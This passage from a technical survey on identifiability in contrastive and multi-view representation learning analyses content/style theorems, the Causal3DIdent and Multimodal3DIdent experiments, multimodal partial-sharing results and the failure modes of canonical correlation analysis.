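Uniformity is then supposed to make the map from content to code invertible. For example, let $c$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the code be $\hat c = 4c(1-c)$, which folds the interval at $c=\tfrac12$ and gives $c$ and $1-c$ the same value. The density of the code is $1/(2\sqrt{1-\hat c})$, which is highest near the fold, so the code is not uniform and the entropy term penalises it. In general, a smooth map that folds has a zero derivative at the fold, so the density of its output goes to infinity there.

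The theorem depends on the encoder being smooth. The code $\lvert 2c-1\rvert$ merges $c$ with $1-c$, as a smooth fold does, but it has a sharp corner and its distribution is exactly uniform. It therefore reaches the minimum of the loss even though it can't distinguish the two halves of a content latent's range. Networks with ReLU or LeakyReLU units are piecewise linear and can compute such corners exactly, and von Kügelgen and colleagues used LeakyReLU encoders in their experiments. So the theorem does not rule out this failure for the networks that people train.

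The proof has a further problem when there are two or more content latents. The absence of folds makes the map one-to-one only locally, and the proof relies on an earlier result to conclude that it is one-to-one overall. This holds for a single content latent or for a closed surface such as a sphere, but an open region in the plane can overlap itself without folding, like a strip of paper that curls round until one end covers the other. With a suitable density of content, the overlapping area is no denser than the rest, so the code is still uniform. The theorem needs some extra condition to exclude such maps. This doesn't affect its argument that the code contains no style, or the theorem for invertible encoders.

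### A test on synthetic latents

In 2021 von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem for ordinary encoders on data with five content and five style latents. The content was Gaussian, and the style was Gaussian with mean $a + Bc$, where the matrix $B$ sets how strongly content influences style. The mixing function was a random three-layer network. They trained a seven-layer encoder with five outputs on InfoNCE, using squared distance as the similarity measure and batches of 6,144 pairs. Then they fitted a flexible regression to predict the true latents from the encoder's output and recorded $R^2$, the share of the latents' variance that the output explains.

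| Chance that each style latent changes | Correlation within content and within style | Content influences style | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder kept practically all of the content in every setting. The style score rises partly because, when content influences style, even a perfect content code predicts style, just as knowing the kind of animal helps one guess its colour. A high style score in the bottom row is therefore compatible with block-identifiability.

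The 0.37 is harder to justify, because content and style were independent in that setting, so a code that held only content would have scored about zero. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that correlated content latents have fewer effective dimensions than five, and that the encoder fills its spare capacity with style because this raises the entropy. Correlated changes of style may also have contributed, since some combinations of the style latents then hardly differ between the views. The code held all of the content but also some style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count all four settings as block-identified, although their definition requires the code to hold all of the content and nothing else.

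They also varied the number of outputs. With too few, the encoder learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content. A single output explained about 0.2 of the variance of five independent content latents, which is what one latent out of five would give, and about 0.4 when the latents were correlated. With too many, the encoder also encoded style. In the correlated setting, three outputs captured nearly all of the content, so five were too many. The theorems assume that $n_c$ is known, which it isn't for photographs.

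The theorem allows the learned representation to be any invertible function of the content, but even a linear regression recovered the content, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 in the hardest setting.

### Rendered scenes with known causes

To study the augmentations that engineers use in practice, von Kügelgen and colleagues built *Causal3DIdent*, a dataset of rendered scenes in which a spotlight shines on one object above a coloured ground. It extends an earlier dataset that contained only teapots and had ten independent latents: the object's position and rotation (three numbers each), the object's hue, the ground's hue, and the spotlight's position and hue. The new version adds six kinds of object (a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head) and makes the object's latents depend on the rest of the scene. For example, a hare usually has a hue close to that of its surroundings.

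They produced the second view either with ordinary image software or by changing chosen latents and looking up the rendered image with the closest latents. The second method is much closer to what the theorem describes. They then trained a standard image network with eight outputs on the pairs, using InfoNCE. The table shows selected results. The class column gives the share of test images whose kind of object a linear classifier identified correctly from the code, and the other columns give $R^2$.

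| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion by software | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Hue latents changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
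| Position latents changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When the latents themselves changed, the results largely followed the theory: the hues that varied disappeared from the code, and the class remained every time. With software augmentations, the code lost roughly the same groups of latents but did not reliably keep the class. Crops and colour distortions don't change an object's class, so the class is content in all these runs. Yet with small crops alone the classifier scored 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes.

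This is probably because the encoder can take a shortcut. Cropping doesn't change the background colour, which is often enough to pick the true partner out of the candidates. With a limited number of negatives, an encoder that already matches images by background hue gains little from learning shapes. Colour distortion removes this shortcut and cropping removes those that depend on position, so with both, the class is the most useful thing to encode. The same pair of augmentations also makes contrastive learning work well on real photographs.

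Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that combining crops with colour distortion isolates class as the only content variable. But in their results with small crops and colour distortion, the code also predicted the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The object's position and rotation depend on its class, so a code for class can partly predict them. The spotlight's position is independent of class, so the encoder must have kept it as well.

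The network's final layer also lost some content. When only the hues changed, the object's vertical position was content, but the final output explained just 0.15 of its variance, against 0.88 for the layer before. Von Kügelgen and colleagues infer that engineers get better results from the earlier layer because it preserves content, and that it holds little more style than the output. That fits the hue latents well, but not the runs in which the positions changed. In those runs the spotlight's position was style, and its $R^2$ was 0.00 at the output and 0.59 in the earlier layer.

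BarlowTwins, which uses no negatives and makes the outputs uncorrelated with each other, gave broadly similar results to InfoNCE, with a class score of 0.87 for large crops and colour distortion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained on more than a million real images of objects that a robotic arm moved. The code explained 0.65 of the variation in object colour with large crops and 0.39 with colour distortion. For background colour, it explained 1.00 and 0.09. The code contained almost nothing about the object's shape under any augmentation. This is weak evidence about the theory, because the images were small and even a network trained with labels explained only a quarter of the variation in shape.

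### Where the assumptions fail

Image augmentation can produce pictures that no setting of a scene's latents could have produced. In *Causal3DIdent*, each hue is a single number, but colour distortion changes colours in about three dimensions. The distorted pictures can have regularities of their own that survive the distortion, and the encoder may learn these instead of the class.

Augmentation software also changes several latents at once in a fixed relation. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees moves an off-centre object and turns it by the same angle, but its distance from the centre stays the same. The assumption on local style changes fails here, and combinations of style latents can be mistaken for content.

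The theorems cover only continuous latents, but an object's class is discrete. They therefore apply only by analogy to the best-known success of augmentation, the recovery of object categories.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also list finite data and imperfect optimisation as limits. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for a neighbouring problem, nonlinear ICA. It links the error in the recovered sources to how far the training loss is above its optimum, and from this derives how much data is enough. Its conditions do not cover content shared between pairs.

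These gaps matter because augmentation strongly influences what a network learns. Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of augmentations matters more than the choice of training method. They think the theory's models of how data arise are still too simple to describe common operations such as heavy cropping.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Style may be useful. For example, a bird classifier needs colour, which an encoder trained with colour distortion discards. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and Ericsson (2023) add several style codes beside the content code. Each style code is invariant to all the augmentations except one, so the code allowed to vary with colour distortion retains colour. They prove that this identifies both the content and the individual style variables.

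Individual content factors are harder to identify, because exact agreement cannot distinguish between them. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) compares an encoder that learns a shape's horizontal and vertical positions with one that learns their sum and difference, which hold the same information. Even if the software jitters the two positions independently from view to view, the ambiguity remains when the jitter has the same variance in both directions, because the sum and difference are then independent too.

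Smith's remedy is to vary the amount of jitter from image to image and record it. Suppose an image has recorded strength $q$ and its two positions have variances $e^{q}$ and $e^{2q}$, which are about 2.7 and 7.4 at $q=1$. The sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, then have a covariance of half the gap between the variances, about $-2.3$, so they are no longer independent and the second encoder violates the model. Smith proves, for Gaussian jitter, that factors whose variances respond differently to the recorded strength are identifiable up to order, scale and shift, while factors that respond alike are identifiable only as a block. The method recovered four factors almost perfectly on synthetic data, and it improved the match between coordinates and factors on simple images of shapes. However, only the content's mean for each image is now constant across views, and the method requires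 knowing in advance which augmentation moves which factor.

Another line of work does not need paired views. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes only separate collections, or domains, such as photographs of men and photographs of women. Facial expression would be content, which has the same distribution in both domains, while the distribution of style differs. A learner looks for a code $\hat c$ with the same distribution in every domain, so the set of latents whose code falls in any given range must have the same probability in every domain. The key assumption is that any set whose membership depends on style has different probabilities in at least two domains. Membership of the learner's sets therefore cannot depend on style, and neither can the code.

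This replaces agreement between individual views with agreement between distributions. The assumption is demanding for a finite number of domains, because it covers every possible set. To recover the style as well, Timilsina and colleagues assume that small changes in content and style move the image in perpendicular directions. If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, their theorem still recovers the content, but traces of content can enter the style code. An earlier paper on unpaired domains, *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024), assumes instead that content and style are independent, and it removes the need to know the numbers of content and style latents.

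*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for latents on a sphere, the optimum of InfoNCE preserves distances only if every latent can change between the two members of a pair, so that from any starting point the partner can fall in every region that the latents occupy. The content and style model breaks this condition because the content stays fixed across views. When some latents stay fixed, a map that distorts distances can reach a strictly lower loss than any map that preserves them.

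That does not contradict the theorem for ordinary encoders, which guarantees only an invertible function of the content, but it means the loss alone gives no reason to expect a simple one. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also tried a corrected loss. Distance-preserving maps are among its optimal solutions, but so are other maps. Their experiments on small photographs were consistent with the view that the encoder's architecture matters more when the augmentations vary fewer latents. The near-perfect linear recovery in the 2021 synthetic test may therefore be partly due to the network and the simple Gaussian data, so the same result can't be assumed for photographs.

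## Several modalities, and latents shared by only some of the views

The theorems on augmentation assume that the same mixing function produces both views. This fits two photographs from one camera, but not a photograph and its caption, because a camera and a writer represent the scene in different ways. The photograph and caption also each have content that the other lacks, such as the photograph's grain or the caption's phrasing. With three or more views, a latent may also appear in only some of them.

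### Pictures and captions

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give each kind of view, or modality, its own mixing function and its own latents:

$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2).$$

As with augmentation, $c$ is the content and $\tilde s$ is a copy of the style $s$ in which some latents have changed. The new latents $m_1$ and $m_2$ are also style in the broad sense, but each exists in only one modality. For example, grain would belong to $m_1$ and phrasing to $m_2$. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ may be unrelated, but each must be smooth and invertible. Content may influence $s$, but $m_1$ and $m_2$ must be independent of each other and of all other latents.

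Invertibility is a less plausible assumption for captions than for pictures, because it requires the sentence to determine the exact value of every latent that went into it. The words "a tall mug" don't determine the mug's exact height, so the height cannot be content. One could split the height into a category that both views contain and a remainder that only the photograph contains. But a category is discrete, and this theorem too covers only continuous latents.

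The theorem concerns two smooth encoders, $g_1$ for pictures and $g_2$ for captions, whose outputs lie in the cube $(0,1)^{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of content latents. If they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac12\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big),$$

then $g_1(x_1)=h_1(c)$ and $g_2(x_2)=h_2(c)$ for invertible functions $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each encoder therefore block-identifies the content from its own modality. With many negatives, this loss approximates the symmetric form of InfoNCE, in which the network must pick the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption. CLIP, a well-known image–text model from 2021, trains on a loss of this kind.

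The proof again relies on perfect agreement between the views. Redrawing the picture's grain, a modality-specific latent, leaves the caption and its code unchanged, so the picture's code can't change either. Agreement also implies $h_1=h_2$, so a picture and its caption receive identical codes.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations and on *Multimodal3DIdent*, a dataset that pairs rendered scenes like those in *Causal3DIdent* with captions. A typical caption gives the object's type, colour and rough position in the picture. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, later trained encoders on the same data with a second picture of each scene as a third view. They report that their scores agree closely with the earlier ones for pictures and captions.

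When the two pictures differed in hues and rotations, the learned code predicted the object's horizontal and vertical position with a score of 1.00, and its kind with a score of 0.82 from the picture and 0.85 from the caption. When the pictures differed in positions, the score for kind rose to 1.00 from both, and the score for horizontal position fell to 0.47 and 0.34. The caption's phrasing, which no picture contains, scored 0.21 in both runs. The result for hue fits less well, because the code still predicted the object's hue with a score of 0.87 in the run where the hues changed. Hue depends partly on the kind of object, so a perfect content code would predict some of it, but Yao and colleagues do not report how much.

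### Any number of partial views

In Daunhawer and colleagues' model, the encoder should discard modality-specific latents. Yao and colleagues note that such a latent may be worth keeping, because another view may share it. In their medical example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show how the fracture affected the surrounding tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. The tests overlap, but none shows everything about the patient.

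Their model has latents $z_1,\dots,z_N$, which may influence one another and have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere. View $k$ depends only on the latents whose indices lie in a set $S_k$, so that $x_k=f_k(z_{S_k})$, where $f_k$ is smooth and invertible. For any set $V$ of two or more views, the content is whatever all of them see:

$$C=\bigcap_{k\in V}S_k.$$

The same latent can therefore be content for one pair of views and style for another.

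Their first theorem gives each view in $V$ a smooth encoder $g_k$ with outputs in $(0,1)^{|C|}$. If the encoders jointly minimise

$$\sum_{k<k'}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_k(x_k)-g_{k'}(x_{k'})\rVert-\sum_{k}H(g_k(x_k)),$$

then $g_k(x_k)=h_k(z_C)$ for every view in the set, where each $h_k$ is a smooth bijection. The encoders thus block-identify what the views share.

The proof here doesn't require perturbing the style. If the code of one view depended on a latent outside $C$, at least one other view in the set would lack that latent. The latent could then vary while the other view stayed fixed, and the two codes would disagree. Yao and colleagues show that $h_k$ is invertible using the same earlier result as von Kügelgen and colleagues, so the proof has the same gap when the content has two or more latents.

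### Four views of six latents

Yao and colleagues' running example has six latents and these four views:

$$S_1=\{1,2,3,4,5\},\quad S_2=\{1,2,3,5,6\},\quad S_3=\{1,2,3,4,6\},\quad S_4=\{1,2,4,5,6\}.$$

Every view depends on $z_1$, $z_2$ and three of the other four latents. There are eleven sets of two or more views, and the block recovered from each set is the intersection of its views' index sets.

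| Views | Latents recovered as a block |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $z_1,z_2,z_3,z_5$ |
| 1 and 3 | $z_1,z_2,z_3,z_4$ |
| 1 and 4 | $z_1,z_2,z_4,z_5$ |
| 2 and 3 | $z_1,z_2,z_3,z_6$ |
| 2 and 4 | $z_1,z_2,z_5,z_6$ |
| 3 and 4 | $z_1,z_2,z_4,z_6$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $z_1,z_2,z_3$ |
| 1, 2 and 4 | $z_1,z_2,z_5$ |
| 1, 3 and 4 | $z_1,z_2,z_4$ |
| 2, 3 and 4 | $z_1,z_2,z_6$ |
| All four | $z_1,z_2$ |

Adding a view can shrink the shared block but not enlarge it. The block shared by all four views also leaves out much of what connects them. Given $z_1$ and $z_2$, views 1 and 2 still depend on each other through $z_3$ and $z_5$. This dependence matters for natural latents over more than two views.

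Learning every block with the first theorem would take seven encoders per view, 28 in all. A second theorem reduces this to one encoder $r_k$ per view, with as many outputs as the view has latents. Each set of views gets a binary mask, the selector, that picks some of the outputs. For view 1, the mask $(1,1,1,0,1)$ could pick the block shared with view 2, and $(1,1,1,1,0)$ the block shared with view 3. Training makes the selected outputs agree across views, and the masks are chosen to select as many outputs as possible while keeping that agreement. The optimum recovers all eleven blocks, even if their sizes are not known beforehand.

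The entropy term favors uniform outputs, which are independent of one another, but the true latents may be dependent. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the entropy after applying a further function $t_k$, so the outputs of $r_k$ can be dependent. The function $t_k$ resembles the projector used in contrastive training. Yao and colleagues concede that finding the best masks is hard in practice, and they usually tune the block sizes as hyperparameters.

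### The identifiability algebra

Given two blocks $z_{C_1}$ and $z_{C_2}$ that the encoders have already recovered, Yao and colleagues derive new ones by three rules:

1. The intersection $z_{C_1\cap C_2}$ is block-identifiable.
2. The complement $z_{C_1\setminus C_2}$ is block-identifiable if it is independent of the intersection.
3. The union $z_{C_1\cup C_2}$ is block-identifiable if the intersection and the two complements are mutually independent.

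For the first rule, one treats the two learned codes as new views and applies the two-view theorem to them. In the example, the block from views 1 and 2 and the block from views 1 and 3 intersect in $\{z_1,z_2,z_3\}$. The table already contains this block for views 1, 2 and 3 together, and in general the full table already contains every block that intersections give. But intersections reduce the data one needs. An encoder for view 1 can compute both codes, so one dataset that pairs view 1 with view 2 and another that pairs view 1 with view 3 are enough, without observing all three views at once.

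Given $\{z_1,z_2,z_3\}$ and $\{z_1,z_2\}$, the complement rule isolates $z_3$, provided $z_3$ is independent of $z_1$ and $z_2$. The other three triples isolate $z_5$, $z_4$ and $z_6$ in the same way. If the required independences hold, four of the six latents can be recovered individually, each up to an invertible function. No rule can separate $z_1$ from $z_2$, because every view contains both. We can't assume the independences, because the latents in the example may influence one another, and the rule gives nothing for any latent that depends on $z_1$ or $z_2$.

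Yao and colleagues also state the complement rule for complements of two or more latents, but independence is not sufficient in that case. Suppose two views share $z_1$, and only the first contains $z_2$ and $z_3$, which are independent standard Gaussians. Rotate the pair $(z_2,z_3)$ by an angle that depends on $z_1$. The rotated pair is again standard Gaussian and independent of $z_1$, and a mixing function that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same views. We therefore cannot tell the two models apart from the data, although the rotated pair is not a function of $(z_2,z_3)$ alone. This problem does not arise for a single latent, because a smooth invertible change that preserves its distribution must either leave it unchanged or reverse its order. The four complements above are all single latents, so the rule is safe for them.

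Independence matters less for unions than the rule implies. The concatenated codes for $z_{C_1}$ and $z_{C_2}$ always carry exactly the information in the union, but they encode the latents shared by the two blocks twice, so the combined code has more coordinates than it needs.

### How well the blocks came out

Yao and colleagues simulated the four-view example much as von Kügelgen and colleagues had simulated content and style, but with a separate mixing network and encoder for each view. When the latents were independent, the code for each set of views explained nearly all the variance of the content those views share and almost none of the variance of the other latents.

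A style score is hard to interpret when the latents are dependent, so they added a check. A linear regression from the true $z_1$ and $z_2$ explained 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71 of the variance of the other four latents, and the learned code for all four views gave very similar figures. This comparison is much better evidence of block-identifiability than a style score alone, because it shows how high the score should be.

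They also matched each coordinate of the code to one true latent and averaged the correlations to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). When the latents were independent, the MCC was between 0.79 and 0.89. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the code recovers more than the blocks. This is weak evidence, at least for the block of $z_1$ and $z_2$, which had the lowest value. A code that mixes two independent factors equally, by a rotation of 45 degrees, still scores 0.71.

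On *Causal3DIdent* with three pictures per scene, the code identified the kind of object perfectly in all seven combinations of changes. It did less well with continuous content. When only the positions changed, the object's hue should have been content, but the code explained 0.32 of its variance. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the finite dataset. The closest rendered scene often does not exactly match the chosen latents, so latents that should be identical differ slightly between the views. The theorem assumes they are exactly equal, and even these small mismatches seem to have kept the code from capturing much of the hue.

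### Earlier results as special cases

The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues and of Daunhawer and colleagues correspond to the case of two views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also use the same mixing function for both views, while Daunhawer and colleagues require the modality-specific latents to be independent of the rest. The correspondence is not quite exact, because augmentation often leaves a style latent unchanged. Its old and new values are then equal, so they have no joint density of the kind that Yao and colleagues assume. The original proofs handle this case directly.

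Francesco Locatello and colleagues studied a related problem in 2020, in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They considered two images from one mixing function, $x_1=f(z)$ and $x_2=f(\tilde z)$, where $\tilde z$ keeps some of the mutually independent factors of $z$ and changes the rest. An encoder and a decoder learn to reconstruct both images, while the algorithm averages the two codes over the coordinates that the images share. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the unchanged factors are the content, and a changed factor and its replacement are two latents that each appear in one view. The averaging forces the codes to agree on the shared coordinates, and the reconstruction prevents them from losing information, as the entropy term does in a contrastive loss.

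Locatello and colleagues obtain individual factors up to reordering, whereas the theorem on a single set of views gives only a block. Obtaining individual factors from that theorem requires different sets of views. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a 2022 result by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues, in which each of $d$ extra views changes a different one of $d$ factors. With three factors, the view that changes the first and the view that changes the second share only the third, so the third can be identified from that pair. The other two can be identified in the same way.

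Yao and colleagues also compared their method with Locatello and colleagues' on two sets of images, using a score that reaches 1 when each coordinate of the code depends on a single factor. Their method scored 0.42 against 0.11 on photographs of real objects with complex shapes, and 0.30 against 0.09 on rendered teapots. They suspect their method did better because it doesn't have to reconstruct complicated images. Both methods were still far from separating the factors, although in theory both can.

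### Recovering single latents from partial overlap

In *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) aim to recover every latent individually, including those found in only one modality. Their mixing functions only have to be injective, so an observation may have more dimensions than there are latents. The relaxation they claim over earlier work is small, because Daunhawer and colleagues already allow observations to lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space.

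Their first theorem recovers the latents that each subset of modalities shares, as a block. It allows shared latents to influence modality-specific ones but not the reverse, and it requires the modality-specific latents of different modalities to be independent given the shared latents. A similar independence condition applies to shared latents that belong to only one of two overlapping modalities.

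The second theorem uses the sparsity of the causal graph to separate the latents inside a block. Suppose $z_1$ influences a latent in another modality and $z_2$ does not. A code that mixes $z_1$ and $z_2$ into both of its coordinates then needs two arrows where the true graph has one. If every such mixture adds arrows, and the learned graph has no more arrows than the true one, the code cannot mix them. Benhamza and colleagues count only the arrows between modalities that have no latents in common, so for each modality there must be at least one other with which it shares no latents.

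Two modalities that share anything cannot satisfy this condition unless there are other modalities. A picture and its caption also fail it, because both contain the kind of object. Benhamza and colleagues nevertheless tested their method on two-modality data and on *Multimodal3DIdent*, where their second theorem does not apply. The table compares their method with that of Yao and colleagues, using the results Benhamza and colleagues report.

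| Data | $R^2$, Benhamza and colleagues | $R^2$, Yao and colleagues | MCC, Benhamza and colleagues | MCC, Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 modalities | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Simulated, 3 modalities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Simulated, 4 modalities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| *Multimodal3DIdent* | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The new method explains more of the variance of the latents, as expected, because it reconstructs each modality and so keeps that modality's private latents. On the MCC, which measures the recovery of single latents, it is level with a method whose theorem guarantees only the recovery of blocks of latents, so the experiments give little support for the new method's stronger theorem. Daunhawer and colleagues' method has an $R^2$ of 0.29 on the two-modality data, but it deliberately discards everything the modalities don't share,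 so the low score is probably weak evidence about how well it recovers the content.

The training method also requires fixing in advance how many latents the modalities share, because the matching problem it solves to link coordinates of different modalities depends on that number.

### Modalities observed only in pairs

Datasets that record many modalities of the same object together are expensive, but paired data are common. The web is full of captioned images, and robots with touch sensors can record touch and vision together. In *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask when such pairs are enough to recover all the latents that connect a given target modality to the others. They draw a graph with a node for each modality and an edge between any two that have paired data.

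Their theorem assumes that the mixing functions are smooth and invertible, and that the target's neighbours in the graph together respond to every direction of the shared latents. Let $A_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of neighbour $j$ with respect to the target's shared latents. The condition asks for matrices $L_j$ such that

$$\sum_j L_jA_j=I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose, for example, that touch shares an object's shape with pictures and its roughness with captions. With the latents in the order shape, roughness, simple derivatives would be $A_{\text{picture}}=(1\;\;0)$ and $A_{\text{caption}}=(0\;\;1)$. Neither neighbour fixes both latents, but with $L_{\text{picture}}=(1\;\;0)^\top$ and $L_{\text{caption}}=(0\;\;1)^\top$ the sum is the identity. Any model that satisfies the invertibility conditions and reproduces the distribution of every observed pair then recovers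 shape and roughness as a block.

When the modalities contain the same latents, one could get much of this from the two-view theorem by learning a code for each pair and concatenating the target's codes. Li and colleagues go further by counting a latent as shared even if it only influences another modality's latents.

They tested a method based on this analysis by adding 3D point clouds and touch to Qwen3-Omni, a large multimodal language model whose weights they kept frozen. The training pairs were text with 3D, text with touch, and images with touch. The model classified objects into 40 categories from their point clouds with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for a simple adapter on the same language model. On a 3D question-answering test it scored 57.6%, slightly above the 56.1% that the unmodified model reached from three ordinary pictures. Its descriptions of touch, which GPT-4 graded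 from 1 to 10, averaged 5.22, compared with 5.03 for the best earlier system.

These scores show that the method is useful, but they hardly test the theorem, because nobody knows the true latents of these data. The 3D experiments had only one kind of pair, so they cannot show whether information from several neighbours combines as the theorem says. Touch had two neighbours, but its gain was small. The adapter also had 9.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 78 million for the full method, which may explain some of the difference on point clouds. When Li and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss from the first stage of training, accuracy on the 40 categories fell to 4.1%, close to the 2.5% expected from random guessing. Without the contrastive loss, it was 54.7%.

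## Recovery of the common factor from correlated views

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a way to find what two views share, in 1936, long before contrastive training. CCA takes a weighted sum of the variables in each view and chooses the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One of Hotelling's examples used schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores. This literature usually calls the shared content the common factor, and the latents that only one view contains private factors.

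### From weighted sums to networks

Karakasis and Saad illustrate the linear case with two mobile-phone base stations. Both stations receive faint signals from phones on the boundary between their cells, and each also receives loud signals from the phones close to it. Each station records a linear mixture of the signals it receives. If there is no noise, the signals are linearly independent, and each station has at least as many antennas as phones it receives, CCA recovers the boundary phones' signals up to an invertible linear map, however loud the other phones are. A method that ranked signals by strength would discard the boundary phones' signals because they are faint.

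Weighted sums are often too simple. In a study of speech, one view might be the positions of the tongue and lips and the other the sound. The spoken phoneme shapes both, but the relation between positions and sound is not linear. In 2013 Galen Andrew and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sums with neural networks, a method called deep CCA. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are encoders with $D$ outputs each, the problem is

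$$\max_{g_1,g_2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[g_1(x_1)\cdot g_2(x_2)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[g_k(x_k)]=0,\quad \mathbb{E}\big[g_k(x_k)\,g_k(x_k)^\top\big]=I.$$

The constraints, known as whitening, give every output a mean of zero and a variance of one, and make the outputs of one encoder uncorrelated with each other. Under them

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert^2 = 2D-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_1(x_1)\cdot g_2(x_2)\big],$$

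so maximising correlation is the same as minimising the distance between the two codes. Deep CCA thus rewards agreement just as contrastive training does, but it prevents collapse by whitening instead of negatives.

### Agreement on only part of the common factor

Let each view be $x_k=f_k(c,m_k)$, where $c$ is the common factor and $m_k$ is the private factor of view $k$. Suppose that each view determines $c$ and that the private factors are independent given $c$. Then two encoders agree perfectly if and only if they compute the same function $\psi(c)$, which can be any function of $c$, because $c$ is a mediator and a mediator determines every redundant latent. With unlimited data, perfect agreement therefore guarantees only that the code is some $\psi(c)$, free of private information.

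Whitening does not make $\psi$ invertible. Let $c=(c_1,c_2)$ be two independent standard Gaussians, and let both encoders compute

$$\Big(c_1,\;\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(c_1^2-1)\Big).$$

Both outputs have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated. The code satisfies every constraint and agrees perfectly across the views, but it contains no information about $c_2$.

Some self-supervised methods use a weaker safeguard, a variance floor. VICReg penalises any output whose standard deviation within a batch falls below a target, and also penalises correlations between outputs. The variance floor excludes the constant code, but the code above incurs neither penalty, so the two together do not guarantee an invertible $\psi$. The entropy term of von Kügelgen and colleagues is stricter. It penalises the code above, whose two outputs always lie on a parabola instead of filling the square evenly.

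### Agreement without any common factor

On a finite sample the problem is worse, because the encoders can agree on values unrelated to what the views share. Karakasis and Saad describe a construction by Karakasis and Nicholas Sidiropoulos that shows this. Let $G$ be the $N \times D$ matrix whose rows are the codes of the $N$ training pairs. Whitening on the sample requires $G^\top G=N I$ and columns that sum to zero. The construction sets $N-D-1$ rows to zero and fills the other $D+1$ with any matrix $V$ that satisfies the same two conditions. Such a $V$ always exists. It needs $D+1$ rows because $D$ rows that sum to zero span at most $D-1$ directions.

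With 1,000 pairs and two outputs, 997 pairs get the code $(0,0)$. The other three get the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin, at a distance of $\sqrt{2N/3}\approx 25.8$. Two sufficiently flexible networks can map both views of each pair to that pair's code. The two views' codes then match perfectly, and they would still match if the captions were shuffled so that every picture had the wrong one.

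Kernel CCA, which came before deep CCA, has the same problem. It draws its functions from a large class that the user fixes by choosing a measure of similarity, the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel and no further restriction, every canonical correlation equals one on any training set of more than two distinct pairs. The usual remedy is to penalize the size of the functions. If the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows, the estimated functions converge to the most strongly correlated ones, though these need not correspond to any latent.

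Deep CCA adds a small constant to its estimates of the outputs' variances, but this doesn't restrict the networks, so the construction still works. Karakasis and Saad point out that the construction also satisfies the losses of VICReg and Barlow Twins within a batch. Requiring each code to reconstruct its own view helps a little, because a decoder returns the same output for all 997 pairs at zero and so can't reconstruct them all. But if the encoders and decoders are flexible enough, any whitened matrix with distinct rows still allows perfect agreement and reconstruction.

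The construction shows what is possible for very flexible networks, though training may never find it. Even so, a high correlation on the training pairs is weak evidence that the views share anything. For kernel CCA, Karakasis and Saad recommend comparing the correlation with the value that the same settings give for unrelated views. Shuffling the pairs would allow the same comparison for networks. Testing on new pairs would also help, since there is no reason to expect a code that merely memorises its training pairs to agree on others.

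### Two ways to recover the whole factor

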